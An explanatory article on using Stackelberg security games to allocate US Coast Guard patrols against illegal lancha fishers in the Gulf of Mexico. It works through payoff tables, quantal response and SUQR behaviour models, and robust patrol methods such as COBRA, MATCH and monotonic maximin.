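# Security games for fisheries patrols: allocating boats against boundedly rational illegal fishers

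## The patrol problem and the game that models it

A security game is a mathematical model for deciding where to send guards when there are too few to cover every place and the people they want to stop can learn their habits. It comes from game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Researchers first used security games to schedule police at airports. From about 2014, a group at the University of Southern California worked with the US Coast Guard to apply them to illegal fishing, where the guards are patrol boats and aircraft and they protect stretches of open sea.

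Le Billon, Ladefoged and Sumaila, in *Casting light on the workings of illegal fishing markets*, estimate that 8.4 to 15.4 million tonnes of illegally caught wild marine fish, worth US$6.2 to 12.2 billion, are traded worldwide each year. That is 8 to 15 per cent of the wild marine catch, according to The Maritime Executive's *Study* (2026), which reports on the same research. Industrial fleets account for 82 to 93 per cent of the tonnage, so small-boat poaching, such as the US Coast Guard deals with in the Gulf of Mexico, is a minor part of the total. Le Billon and colleagues also doubt that chasing individual offenders is the best use of effort, and would rather see governments cut fishing subsidies and tighten port controls. Patrol designers take subsidies and port controls as given and work out what the existing boats can do.

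Patrols require many vessels for the number of boats they catch. On 11 August 2026, South Korea sent 31 vessels against foreign boats lingering near Yeonpyeong Island, close to the sea boundary with North Korea. They seized eight Chinese boats and expelled 24 others, according to Financial News' *Government Steps Up Crackdown on Illegal Chinese Fishing Boats* (2026). That is roughly one enforcement vessel for each boat caught or driven off, a ratio that would be very hard to sustain along a whole coast for a whole season.

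### Lanchas in the Gulf of Mexico

The Southern California group's main case at sea is the US part of the Gulf of Mexico. Mexican crews, many of them from Playa Bagdad, a beach just south of the Texas border, cross into US waters to catch red snapper and shark. They use lanchas, slim boats 20 to 30 feet long with an outboard motor, and the group's papers also call the crews Lanchas. According to the Washington Examiner's *Inside the US’s mission to fight illegal fishing*, the boats are blue and white and sit so low in the water that some radars miss them. They often travel at night. In 2021, the Coast Guard estimated that it detected about 10 per cent of incursions, according to NPR's *A Battle On The Gulf*.

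Even a detected boat usually gets away. In fiscal years 2023 and 2024, the Coast Guard detected 546 vessels that it suspected of fishing illegally in US waters and intercepted 116 of them, about 21 per cent, against a target of 40 per cent. The rest escaped because no boat or aircraft was free to pursue them, according to The Maritime Executive's *Audit*, which reports on a review by the Inspector General of the Department of Homeland Security. Fisheries enforcement took 4 per cent of the service's mission hours. National Fisherman's *Inspector general says Coast Guard misses illegal fishing in US waters* reports that 511 of the detections and 114 of the interceptions were in the Gulf.

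Multiplying the 10 per cent by the 21 per cent gives a crew about a 2 per cent chance of capture on any one trip. The true chance may well be higher, because the two figures come from different years and border officers have had a tethered balloon with radar and cameras over the area since late 2022. It is still low enough for crews to keep coming back. States Newsroom's *Cartel catch* reports that one captain caught in April 2025 had 28 earlier arrests for illegal fishing. In a May 2026 briefing, the U.S. Coast Guard (2026) said it was still working out how to use its available resources in the Gulf to intercept a larger share.

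The patrol problem is a game because the crews can respond to the patrols. *Robust Protection of Fisheries with COmPASS*, by Haskell, Kar and colleagues (2014), explains that the Coast Guard assumes crews can watch its boats and aircraft leave base, return and move about on open water. COmPASS is the patrol-planning system they built for the Coast Guard. The crews also seem to know well where the fish are. If the Coast Guard always guards the richest ground, the crews can fish the second richest undisturbed.

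### Grounds, payoffs and coverage

In a Stackelberg security game, a defender first commits to a randomised allocation of patrols, and attackers observe it before choosing their targets. Here the defender is the fisheries agency, the attackers are the fishers, and the targets are grounds, the cells of a grid laid over the sea. Haskell and colleagues divided one part of the Gulf into 625 cells, each 3 miles by 4.2 miles.

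Each fishing ground has four payoffs, two for the attacker (marked *a*) and two for the defender (marked *d*). On a given trip, one payoff applies to each player, depending on whether the fisher meets a patrol there.

| | Patrol at the ground | No patrol at the ground |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fisher receives | penalty Pᵃ | reward Rᵃ |
| Defender receives | reward Rᵈ | penalty Pᵈ |

Penalties are normally negative numbers. For the Gulf, Haskell and colleagues made the fisher's reward rise with the amount of fish in the cell and fall with the cell's distance from the fisher's base, because longer trips burn more fuel. The fisher's penalty is the value of the confiscated boat, which the defender counts as a gain, and the defender's penalty is the value of the stolen fish. They treat the game as zero-sum, meaning one side's gain is the other's loss.

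Real payoffs are harder to estimate. A boat owner at Playa Bagdad told NPR that a buyer might pay $75 for a batch of small Mexican snapper and $250 for a load of big US ones. He said each of his three captures had cost him at least $15,000 for a new boat and motor. But Texas fishermen and law enforcement widely suspect that the Gulf Cartel helps crews replace lost boats, in which case capture costs the crew less than the boat is worth. The penalty can also change. US prosecutors have begun to charge crews under the Lacey Act, a wildlife-trafficking law that carries prison terms, and by May 2026 the US Coast Guard had counted 24 convictions. Detections of lanchas fell from 250 in 2024 to just over 100 in 2025, but a Coast Guard officer told States Newsroom it was too early to say whether the prosecutions were making a difference.

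A pure strategy for the defender is one complete patrol plan, which fixes where every boat goes. With four grounds and two boats, for instance, one plan sends a boat to each of the first two grounds and leaves the others empty. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over such plans, from which the agency draws each day's patrol. The coverage of a ground, written x, is the probability that a patrol is there. *Addressing Scalability and Robustness in Security Games with Multiple Boundedly Rational Adversaries*, by Brown, Haskell and Tambe, calculates coverage by adding up the probabilities of all the plans that include the ground. Their MIDAS program also plans patrols for the Gulf. Coverage lies between 0 and 1 at each ground, and its total cannot exceed the patrol effort available.

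If a fisher goes to a ground with coverage x, the defender's expected utility, the average result over many such trips, is

Uᵈ = x·Rᵈ + (1 − x)·Pᵈ

and the fisher's is

Uᵃ = x·Pᵃ + (1 − x)·Rᵃ.

### Two grounds and one boat

Suppose there are only two grounds. The fisher gains 8 from an undisturbed trip to ground A and 3 from one to ground B, but loses 2 if caught at either. The game is zero-sum, so the defender gains 2 from a capture and loses 8 or 3 from an undisturbed trip. Total coverage is 0.8, as when a single boat sails four days in five and guards one ground each time.

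With coverage x on A, a trip there is worth 8(1 − x) − 2x = 8 − 10x to the fisher. With coverage y on B, a trip there is worth 3(1 − y) − 2y = 3 − 5y. A perfectly rational fisher goes wherever the value is higher, so the defender wants to make the higher value as small as possible. Putting all the coverage on A reduces the value of A to 0 but leaves B at 3, so the fisher goes to B. An even split leaves A at 4.

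The best patrol makes the two grounds equally attractive. Setting 8 − 10x equal to 3 − 5y, with x + y = 0.8, gives x = 0.6 and y = 0.2. Both grounds then yield the fisher 2, and the defender loses 2 a trip. Any shift in coverage makes one ground more attractive. Moving 0.1 from B to A raises the fisher's payoff at B to 2.5, and moving 0.1 from A to B raises the payoff at A to 3. The agency would draw lots each morning, sending the boat to A with probability 0.6 and to B with probability 0.2, and keeping it in port otherwise.

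Drawing lots matters as much as the proportions. If the agency instead followed a timetable that the fishers had figured out, the fishers would take 3 from B whenever the boat was at A and 8 from A on all other days. The best timetable sends the boat to A every time it sails, and the fishers still average 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 8 = 4 a trip. That is twice what they make against the random patrol, which uses the same boat for the same number of days.

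This gain depends on the fishers knowing only the odds, which is doubtful in the Gulf. A crew that can see the cutter tied up in port knows that A is free that day and takes 8. If the cutter has sailed, it is at A with probability 0.75 and at B with probability 0.25, so B is the better trip, worth 1.75. Over all days such a crew averages 3, where the simple model predicts 2. Haskell and colleagues assume that crews know the distribution of patrols but do not model their knowledge of whether the cutter is in port, so their model probably overstates what randomising achieves against crews who watch the harbour.

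### How fishing differs from terrorism

The early security games dealt mostly with terrorists. Tambe, Jiang and colleagues describe several that went into use in *Computational Game Theory for Security*: ARMOR, which began randomising road checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles International Airport in 2007; IRIS, which began scheduling US air marshals on international flights in 2009; and PROTECT, which the Coast Guard adopted for the port of Boston in 2011. The typical attacker in these models strikes once, after careful surveillance, so it is somewhat reasonable to assume that he knows how likely the defender is to protect each target and picks the best one.

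Fishers are different, as Fang, Stone and Tambe (2015) point out in *When Security Games Go Green*. There are many of them and they return repeatedly, so the game runs over many rounds, each a period such as a month or a quarter during which the defender keeps one mixed strategy. No single trip justifies weeks of reconnaissance, so fishers may have only a rough or outdated idea of the odds of meeting a patrol. Frequent offending also leaves a record of where people have fished, from which an agency can try to learn how they choose where to fish.

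The claim that fishers do little surveillance is compatible with the Coast Guard's belief that Lanchas watch its boats, because seeing a cutter leave is easy, whereas estimating the coverage of several hundred cells would take months of careful notes. An agency has far more records of illegal fishing than of terrorist attacks, but Haskell and colleagues still found too few in the Gulf to fit a reliable statistical model, and the records cover only the incursions that somebody noticed.

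### Fishers who do not maximise

For these reasons, fishers are unlikely to be perfectly rational. A boundedly rational fisher chooses better options more often than worse ones but does not always choose the best. A crew may go to A out of habit, misjudge the coverage, or care more about a big catch than about the risk to the boat.

In the two-ground example, the 0.6 and 0.2 patrol is safe against all of these fishers. Both grounds yield 2, so a fisher who tosses a coin makes 2 on average, and so does one who always goes to B. In zero-sum games generally, the best commitment against a rational opponent is also the maximin strategy, the one with the best worst-case expected result (De Nittis and Trovò, 2018, *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games*).

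But a safe patrol also gains nothing from the fishers' mistakes. Suppose that seven trips in ten go to A whatever the coverage, because the big snapper are there. The defender could then put all 0.8 on A. Trips to A would yield nothing on average and trips to B would yield 3, so the fishers would average 0.9 instead of 2. But the defender may have misread the fishers. If they notice that B is unguarded and all go there, they make 3 a trip, more than the 2 they would make under the safe patrol.

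The best patrol against a perfectly rational fisher can do badly when the game is not zero-sum. Coast Guard crews in the Gulf have found sea turtles and dolphins in abandoned gill nets, a loss that matters to the defender but not to the fisher. Suppose that an undisturbed trip to B costs the defender 20 and the fisher's payoffs stay the same. The best patrol against a perfectly rational fisher barely changes. With coverage of 0.59 on A and 0.21 on B, A is worth 2.1 to the fisher and B is worth 1.95, so the fisher always picks A and the defender loses only 2.1. Real fishing crews could hardly tell 2.1 from 1.95. If they made half of their trips to B, the defender's average loss would be about 8.7.

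Brown and colleagues also note in general terms that a patrol that is optimal in theory against a rational adversary can perform poorly against people. The amount an agency could gain or lose by departing from that patrol depends on the probability that a fisher picks each fishing ground. The COmPASS and MIDAS teams both estimate that probability with a formula called subjective utility quantal response (SUQR).

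## Predicting which ground a fisher will choose

SUQR builds on an older model from economics, quantal response (QR), which McKelvey and Palfrey developed for games in 1995. In quantal response, the probability that a fisher chooses a ground rises exponentially with the ground's expected value. If Uₜ is the fisher's expected utility at ground t, the probability of a trip there is

qₜ = exp(λ·Uₜ) / Σₛ exp(λ·Uₛ)

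The sum runs over all the grounds, so the probabilities add up to 1. Under this formula, fishers often pick the slightly worse of two grounds with nearly equal value, but they seldom pick one that is much worse than the best.

The parameter λ represents the fisher's rationality. In the two-ground example with coverage split evenly, 0.4 on each ground, a trip to A is worth 4 to the fisher and a trip to B is worth 1. At λ = 0 these values drop out of the formula and the fisher picks at random, so half of the trips go to A. That share rises to 84 per cent at λ = 0.55 and 91 per cent at λ = 0.76. It approaches 100 per cent as λ → ∞, where the fisher behaves like the perfectly rational attacker assumed in early security games. The size of λ depends on the units of the payoffs. Halving every payoff has the same effect as halving λ, so a value estimated from points in a game has to be converted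 before it can be used with payoffs in dollars.

The value 0.55 comes from 80 people playing an online game, and 0.76 from earlier experiments. For *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games* (2013), Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues hired players through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each player chose one of eight gates to open, knowing that guards stood at three of them. The screen showed each gate's reward, penalty and probability of having a guard. Each point was worth one cent.

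Only about a third of the choices went to the gate with the highest expected value. QR predicted the spread of choices over all eight gates much better than perfect rationality did. The distance between predicted and actual shares was 0.22 or 0.23 for QR, depending on λ, and 0.76 for perfect rationality. The two models are equally good at predicting the most popular gate, because both rank the same gate first. Guard allocations designed for QR players earned the defender significantly more than the maximin allocation in all seven sets of payoffs in the main experiment.

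Yang and colleagues noticed that players also tended to choose poorly guarded gates. In two further games, more than 10 per cent of players opened a gate that the QR-based allocations had left with little cover, even though a loss there would badly hurt the defender. Adding a bonus for the least guarded gate to the QR formula produced significantly better allocations in both games.

### A weighted sum in place of expected value

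Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, kept the exponential formula but dropped expected value. In their model, SUQR, a fisher scores each ground by a weighted sum of its coverage, reward and penalty:

qₜ is proportional to exp(w1·xₜ + w2·Rₜ + w3·Pₜ)

R and P are the fisher's own payoffs, and each set of weights w = (w1, w2, w3) describes one fisher type. The coverage weight w1 is normally negative because patrols deter fishers. The penalty weight w3 is normally positive because penalties are themselves negative numbers. A separate λ is unnecessary because a more rational fisher has weights that are all larger in magnitude.

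Adding a probability to a payoff, as a weighted sum does, looks like a mistake because extra coverage then lowers the score by the same amount at every ground. An expected value multiplies the two, so coverage matters more where more is at stake. In the two-ground example, ten more percentage points of coverage lower the value of a trip to A by 1 but a trip to B by only 0.5.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the weighted sum may predict better because people use simple rules of thumb. A player who glances at eight gates may look for one with a decent reward and few guards, without multiplying anything. Psychologists have also found in other fields that simple combinations of features predict well, while complex models can fit noise. The weighted sum is also more flexible. Expected value fixes how much extra reward makes up for a given rise in coverage, and QR can adjust only how consistently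 people follow that trade-off, whereas SUQR estimates the trade-off itself from people's choices.

### Fitting the weights

Nguyen and colleagues estimate the weights by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the weights that make the observed choices most probable. Suppose that the record holds N trips made under one patrol strategy, Nₜ of them to ground t. The logarithm of the likelihood is

log L = Σₜ Nₜ·log qₜ = w1·Σₜ Nₜxₜ + w2·Σₜ NₜRₜ + w3·Σₜ NₜPₜ − N·log Σₜ exp(w1·xₜ + w2·Rₜ + w3·Pₜ)

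The first three terms are linear in the weights. The last subtracts the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, which is convex (it curves upwards), so the whole expression is concave. An algorithm that keeps increasing its value will therefore reach the maximum rather than get stuck at a lower peak. At the maximum, the average coverage, reward and penalty of the predicted choices equal those of the actual choices. If the record covers several patrol strategies, the analyst adds up one such expression for each, and the total is still concave.

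More than one set of weights can fit the data equally well, though. If the penalty is the same at every ground, the term w3·P cancels out of the formula, and no amount of data can determine w3. This happens in the two-ground example, and it would happen in the Gulf if crews stood to lose a boat of the same value wherever the Coast Guard caught them. A similar problem arises if the agency always puts the most coverage on the richest grounds. Reward and coverage then rise together, which makes it hard to separate their effects on where crews fish.

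The trips in the record come from different people. Nguyen and colleagues had too few choices from each player to fit weights for each one, so they pooled the choices and fitted weights for the population as a whole.

### How well SUQR predicts

Nguyen and colleagues first fitted the weights using ten games with eight gates and three guards, played by 33 people. The fitted weights were (−9.85, 0.37, 0.15). With these weights, ten extra percentage points of coverage cancel about 2.7 points of reward, on a scale where rewards go up to 10.

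They then tried the model on 100 other payoff structures, using a chi-squared test to check whether the players' choices differed from the predictions by more than chance would explain. SUQR's predictions fitted in 51 per cent of the structures and QR's in 8 per cent. A version with five weights, which added the defender's reward and penalty, fitted in 44 per cent, so the additions did not help.

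In the two-ground example, SUQR and QR give very different predictions. With coverage of 0.6 on A and 0.2 on B, both grounds are worth 2 to the fisher, so QR predicts an even split whatever the value of λ. Under SUQR, A scores −9.85 × 0.6 + 0.37 × 8 − 0.15 × 2 = −3.25 and B scores −1.16, so the fisher is predicted to choose B about 89 per cent of the time.

This preference makes no difference to the defender until the agency changes the patrol. The agency can exploit it by moving some coverage from A to B. With coverage of 0.56 on A and 0.24 on B, a trip to A is worth 2.4 and a trip to B is worth 1.8. The fisher now chooses B about 79 per cent of the time, and the defender's expected loss falls from 2 to about 1.93. That is roughly the best the agency can do against this type, because any larger shift sends too many trips back to A.

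The reduction in loss is less than 4 per cent, and it depends on the weights being right. A perfectly rational fisher would go to A every time, and the agency would lose 2.4. A QR fisher with λ = 0.76 would go there 61 per cent of the time, and the agency would lose about 2.17 on average. In this small zero-sum game, the agency risks more than it stands to gain.

The weights also change with the players and the size of the game. Nguyen and colleagues refitted them to 27 current or former members of an elite Israeli intelligence unit, and to online players facing 24 gates and nine guards. The last column of the table shows the result of applying each set of weights to the two-ground example at coverage of 0.6 and 0.2.

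| Players | Coverage w1 | Reward w2 | Penalty w3 | Share of trips to B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Online, 8 gates | −9.85 | 0.37 | 0.15 | 89% |
| Intelligence experts, 8 gates | −11.0 | 0.54 | 0.35 | 85% |
| Online, 24 gates | −15.29 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 97% |

When Nguyen and colleagues fitted QR to both groups, the intelligence experts were somewhat more rational than the online players, with a λ of 0.91 against 0.77. All three fits predict a strong preference for B, but the gap between 85 and 97 per cent is large enough to change the best patrol, even though the groups were playing variants of the same simple game.

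### Players who come back

A fisher who returns month after month can learn from earlier trips, unlike a player in a one-off game. In *A Game of Thrones*, Kar, Fang and colleagues tested SUQR on people who played five rounds, spread over a little more than two weeks on average. Players acted as poachers and placed a snare in one of a park's 25 cells, using a map that showed the coverage of each cell. Rangers guarded nine cells at a time. Between rounds, the team refitted its model of the players and recomputed the patrol. Each model was tested on a separate group, and about 38 people in each group finished all five rounds.

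When fitted to the first round, plain SUQR wrongly gave coverage a positive weight (2.876 in one park layout and 1.435 in another), which would mean that poachers are attracted to rangers. The players had mostly chosen cells with moderate or very low coverage. Kar and colleagues prove that with a positive coverage weight the best patrol is a pure strategy, which leaves the same cells unguarded every day.

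Kar and colleagues think the trouble is that people distort probabilities. They replaced coverage x in the weighted sum with

f(x) = δ·x^γ / (δ·x^γ + (1 − x)^γ)

and estimated δ and γ along with the weights. The coverage weight then turned negative, as it should be. The fitted curves were S-shaped. In one layout δ was 1.2 and γ was 1.6, so a 20 per cent chance of meeting a ranger counted as about 12 per cent and a 60 per cent chance as about 70. Prospect theory, the best-known psychological account of choice under risk, has people exaggerating small probabilities instead. But Dehghani Abbasi, Short and colleagues, in *Human Adversaries in Opportunistic Crime Security Games*, also found the reverse of prospect theory when they compared ten models on a game that simulated theft on a metro. If fishing crews are similar, a thin spread of coverage over hundreds of cells will deter them less than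 plain SUQR predicts.

The positive weights may have arisen because the fits could not separate the effect of patrol coverage from that of animal density. The first-round patrol was a maximin patrol, which generally puts more coverage where there are more animals. The same two fits also gave reward a negative weight, which would mean that poachers preferred areas with fewer animals. However, the curve kept its S-shape through later rounds with different patrols.

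The players also reacted to the result of the previous round. After a successful attack, 75 per cent of them next chose a cell with similar coverage, animals, penalty and distance from their starting point. After a failure, 52 per cent did. Kar and colleagues built this into a model called SHARP, which assigns each combination of features an attractiveness. This is the number of successes minus failures, divided by total attempts and averaged over the rounds so far. High attractiveness weakens the deterrent effect of coverage and distance and strengthens the pull of the animals. In their worked example, the score of a cell where every attack had succeeded rises from −0.29 to 0.855, which roughly triples its odds against a cell whose score stays the same. In the Gulf, where only about one trip in fifty seems to end in capture, a rule of this kind would predict that crews mostly return to where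 they fished before.

Kar and colleagues' third objection is that early data cover too little of the attack surface, their term for the full range of possible feature combinations. A single patrol strategy exposes players to only a small part of this range, so recording more choices under that strategy does not show how they would respond to coverage levels they have never seen. For combinations players have not seen, SHARP uses data from the five most similar ones they have. It also applies only a quarter of the attractiveness adjustment after the first round, and the full adjustment only after the fourth.

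Every model except SHARP did badly in the second round. In the layout with most animals near the park's edges, the defender scored −5.26 using SUQR with distorted probabilities, against −0.18 with the maximin patrol and −0.1 with SHARP. In the layout with most animals near the centre, the same version of SUQR beat maximin from the third round on, but did not make up its earlier losses until the fifth. A version of the robust method used in COmPASS also lost heavily in the second round. Such losses matter for a fishery because the stock may not recover from a bad round. SHARP did significantly better than the other models throughout, although its lead over maximin in the second round was small.

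Some of the early losses may come from the fitting method. Maximum likelihood picks a single best set of weights even when there is little data. In a companion paper, *Learning Bounded Rationality Models of the Adversary in Repeated Stackelberg Security Games*, Kar, Fang and colleagues instead kept a range of possible weights and updated the probability of each after every attack. One version predicted second-round choices significantly better in four of six data sets. They tested it only against recorded choices and did not run patrols based on it.

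*Comparing human behavior models in repeated Stackelberg security games* (2016) extends the SHARP experiments to wildlife security experts at a national park in Indonesia, where SHARP again performed best. It also supports the weighted sum, which predicted choices better than a prospect-theory formula that multiplies payoffs by distorted probabilities.

### Nine models on the same choices

SUQR is one of many ways to score a ground. In *Empirical Comparisons of Descriptive Multi-objective Adversary Models in Stackelberg Security Games*, Cui and John (2014) compared nine, using more than 25,000 games from three experiments with the eight gates. All nine turn scores into probabilities with the same exponential formula. The table gives results for three of them on the Akaike information criterion, which measures misfit and adds a penalty for each extra parameter. Lower values are better, and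 only values in the same row are comparable.

| Experiment | Players | QR | SUQR | SUQR with five weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I | 102 | 15,036 | 14,670 | 14,658 |
| II | 653 | 60,674 | 52,014 | 43,265 |
| III | 294 | 33,334 | 25,445 | 22,592 |

QR ranked last of the nine models in every experiment. SUQR improved on it each time, but the five-weight version did far better than SUQR in the two larger experiments, which contradicts what Nguyen and colleagues found. Players in those experiments gave the defender's payoffs about as much weight as their own. Some may have wanted to hurt the defender, a motive Cui and John think plausible for terrorists. It is less plausible for a crew that wants to sell snapper. In a zero-sum model like the one Haskell and colleagues use for the Gulf, the defender's payoffs mirror the fisher's, so the two extra weights merge into w2 and w3.

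Cui and John also looked for the best model for each player. SUQR was best for 94 of the 1,049 players and the five-weight version for 381, while the rest were spread across the other seven models. They conclude that no single model accounts for most people and that a defender needs to distinguish types of attacker. Weights fitted to all players together may describe an average that hardly any individual matches.

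The most accurate model does not always give the best patrol, because an error about a ground of little value makes almost no difference to the defender. *End-to-End Game-Focused Learning of Adversary Behavior in Security Games* (2019) uses the data of Nguyen and colleagues to test a method that trains the predictive model to improve the resulting patrol. The method beat the usual approach of fitting a model first and planning the patrol afterwards by up to 33 per cent in the eight-target games, but not when there were fewer than ten games to learn from.

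### From online volunteers to working fishers

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people playing a computer game for small payments. They could see the exact coverage of each gate, which no crew in the Gulf can do, and they risked a few cents rather than a boat. Some of their behaviour also had more to do with the game than with risk. *End-to-End Game-Focused Learning* mentions the effects of practice and of a target's position on the screen, neither of which is in the model. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that laboratory conditions and players differ from real ones, and propose starting with the fitted parameters and adjusting them as field data arrive.

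SUQR is mathematically the same as the conditional logit, as Dehghani Abbasi and colleagues point out, and economists have used closely related models for decades to explain where fishing boats go. *Thirty years of fleet dynamics modelling using discrete-choice models* reviews that work and groups the drivers of fishers' choices into six types, including the presence of other vessels. Sultan, in *Fishing location choice and risk preferences among small fishers*, found that attitudes to risk help determine where small-scale fishers in Mauritius go. This record makes an exponential choice formula a reasonable choice for modelling illegal crews too. But these models were built to explain ordinary fishing effort, so they are of little help in estimating the weight SUQR needs most, the one on patrol coverage. They also include influences that the three-weight version of SUQR leaves out.

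This family of models has done less well on records of real poaching. *Cloudy with a Chance of Poaching* (Kar, Ford and colleagues, 2017) used rangers' records from 2003 to 2015 for Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda, divided into 2,522 cells. The best existing model, CAPTURE, used a weighted sum much like SUQR's and a second formula for the chance that rangers would notice an attack. It sometimes predicted near-certain attacks in 80 per cent of the cells. A combination of decision trees, which sort cells by asking simple questions about their features, scored about 3.5 times as high.

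One reason they give is that CAPTURE's fitting procedure concentrated on predicting what rangers would find, at the expense of predicting where poachers would go. The records make this hard to avoid, because snares are easy to miss and a cell with no recorded attack may still have had several. The Coast Guard's records for the Gulf have the same gap. Weights fitted to them would reflect where the Coast Guard was looking as well as where crews like to fish.

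## Robust patrols that avoid a behaviour model

An agency that does not trust its estimates of how fishers choose can still plan for imperfect choices. Between 2010 and 2013, researchers proposed three designs that protect the defender against a range of mistakes without predicting which ones people will make. COBRA guards against any choice that is nearly as good for the fisher as the best one. MATCH limits how much the defender can lose from each mistake. Monotonic maximin guards against every fisher who picks better grounds at least as often as worse ones. All three still require the fisher's payoffs to calculate the expected value of each choice to the fisher.

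In a zero-sum game, a fisher's mistake can only help the defender, so all three designs give the maximin patrol, although the second part of COBRA, which deals with mistaken beliefs, can still change it. The designs would therefore add little to the zero-sum model that Haskell and colleagues used for the Gulf. They matter more when the two sides value outcomes differently, as in the turtle example, where an undisturbed trip to ground B is worth 3 to the fisher and −20 to the defender.

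In that example, under the patrol that is best against a perfectly rational fisher, the defender loses only 2.1 on a trip to A but 15.4 on a trip to B. Under the maximin patrol, with coverage of 0.175 on A and 0.625 on B, the defender loses 6.25 either way. This patrol is safe but wasteful, because it concentrates on B, where the fisher can expect to make nothing, while a trip to A is worth 6.25 to him. An agency would like a patrol between these two.

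### COBRA: guarding against near-best choices

Pita, Jain and colleagues (2010) introduced COBRA, short for Combined Observability and Rationality Assumption, in *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games*. In COBRA's model, the fisher may choose any ground whose expected value to him is within ε of the best. COBRA finds the patrol that does best if he picks whichever of these grounds is worst for the defender. At ε = 0, this is the usual patrol against a perfectly rational fisher. Once ε is more than twice the fisher's largest payoff, he may choose any ground, and the result is the maximin patrol.

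With ε = 1 in the turtle example, the best patrol has coverage of 0.53 on A and 0.27 on B. A trip to A is then worth 2.67 to the fisher and a trip to B 1.67, which puts B just out of range. The defender loses only 2.67 if the fisher goes to A, but 14.1 if he goes to B. This sharp cutoff is COBRA's main weakness, because COBRA does not limit the damage from a choice slightly outside the range.

The second part of COBRA deals with what fishers believe about the patrols. Psychologists have found that people who know nothing about a set of possible events tend to treat them as equally likely, and are slow to move away from that belief as evidence comes in. Pita and colleagues represent this anchoring by mixing the true patrol with a uniform one. In terms of coverage, the fisher believes that a ground has coverage

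x′ = α·x̄ + (1 − α)·x

where x̄ is the average coverage over all grounds. A fisher who has seen nothing has α = 1, and one who knows the true odds has α = 0.

A defender can exploit this belief even in a zero-sum game. Suppose the agency puts all 0.8 of its coverage on A, and α is 0.5. The fisher then believes coverage is 0.6 on A and 0.2 on B, so both grounds look worth 2 to him. If his beliefs are any closer to uniform, he goes to A, where he actually makes nothing on average. But if he discovers that B is never guarded, the agency loses 3 a trip, or 20 with the turtles.

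Pita and colleagues tested COBRA on 218 people, students in the main experiments, who played 2,960 games. In each game, the player chose one of eight doors, three of which had a pirate behind them. Players were shown 0, 5 or 20 earlier placements of the pirates, or the exact probabilities. The main comparison was with DOBSS, the program used for patrols at Los Angeles airport, which plans for a perfectly rational attacker. All the COBRA patrols used ε = 2.5 on a payoff scale from −10 to 10, which put three or four doors in range.

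In the first of four payoff structures, when players could see the exact probabilities, the defender averaged −0.33 with one version of COBRA and −2.19 with DOBSS. *The Human Element* (Pita, 2012) helps explain the gap with a breakdown of players' choices. DOBSS predicted a payoff of 0.39 for the defender, but only 12.5 per cent of players chose a door that gave the defender that much. COBRA without anchoring predicted −0.36, and 70 per cent of players chose a door that gave at least that.

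These games somewhat favoured COBRA, because Pita and colleagues designed three of the four payoff structures so that small departures from the rational choice would hurt the defender. Even so, DOBSS did significantly better than every other patrol in the third structure when players knew the exact probabilities. COBRA did better there (−1.35 against −1.5 for DOBSS) only after the team tried a different α on 40 new players.

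Anchoring mattered most when players had made no observations. In the second structure, raising α from 0 to 1 increased the defender's average from −1.46 to 0.7. A new fishing crew might be similarly easy to mislead, but crews that return month after month would eventually notice the gaps. Players who were given the exact probabilities had no reason to guess, so α = 0 should have worked best for them, yet intermediate values did better in three of the four structures. Pita suggests that people struggle to compare doors when coverage is spread nearly evenly. If so, α was partly correcting for something other than mistaken beliefs, and an agency could not set it just by estimating how much crews have seen.

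### MATCH: limiting the cost of each mistake

MATCH replaces COBRA's cutoff with a sliding limit. Pita, John and colleagues, in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, let the defender plan for the fisher's best choice, but require that a worse choice cost the defender at most β times what it costs the fisher. If b is the fisher's best ground and γ is the payoff that the defender plans on, the constraint is

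β·(Uᵃ_b − Uᵃₜ) ≥ γ − Uᵈₜ

for every ground t whose coverage is less than 1. The program makes γ as large as it can, but γ cannot exceed the defender's expected utility at b.

In the turtle example, let x be the coverage on A, which leaves 0.8 − x for B. As long as A is the better ground, a fisher who goes to B instead gives up

(8 − 10x) − (3 − 5(0.8 − x)) = 9 − 15x

and the defender's extra loss is

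(−8 + 10x) − (−20 + 22(0.8 − x)) = 32x − 5.6.

With β = 1, the constraint becomes 9 − 15x ≥ 32x − 5.6, so x, the coverage on A, can be at most 0.31. The fisher's best ground is A, so the defender wants x as high as possible and sets coverage to 0.31 on A and 0.49 on B. The defender loses 4.9 on a trip to A and 9.2 on a trip to B. The difference of about 4.3 equals what the fisher gives up by going to B.

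With β = 2, coverage on A rises to 0.38, and the defender loses 4.2 on a trip to A and 10.8 on a trip to B. Setting β to 0 gives the maximin patrol, and a very large β gives the patrol for a perfectly rational fisher. Pita and colleagues set β to 1 throughout and left how to choose it for later work.

MATCH patrols are also much faster to compute than patrols based on quantal response (QR), because MATCH is a mixed-integer linear program, a standard type of problem that commercial software can solve. Pita writes in a thesis that PROTECT, the Coast Guard's port security system, began using MATCH to randomise patrols in spring 2012, but in the abstract Pita describes the Coast Guard work as still under evaluation.

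### Monotonic maximin: guarding against every orderly fisher

The more a fisher loses by choosing badly, the more MATCH allows the defender to lose, so its protection weakens as fishers become less rational. In *Monotonic Maximin*, Jiang, Nguyen and colleagues wanted a fixed guarantee that did not depend on a parameter such as β or ε. They assume only that the fisher never picks a worse ground more often than a better one, and that he picks equally good grounds equally often. The monotonic maximin patrol gives the defender the best worst-case result against all such fishers.

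This covers QR fishers at every level of rationality λ, and any mixture of them. It also makes the worst case easy to find for a given patrol. The most damaging fisher spreads his trips evenly over his K best grounds, for some number K, and never goes anywhere else. The defender therefore looks for

max over x of min over K of (1/K)·Σ Uᵈₜ(x)

where the sum runs over the fisher's K best grounds, and grounds of equal value enter the sum together.

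In the turtle example, this gives the same patrol as plain maximin. A fisher who splits his trips evenly between A and B satisfies the assumption, and his trips to B are so damaging that the defender has to plan for them. With more targets, the assumption can help, as in Jiang and colleagues' example with three targets and one guard.

| Patrol | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 | Defender's worst case |
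| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximin | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.47 | −4.38 |
| Monotonic maximin | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.10 | −3.65 |

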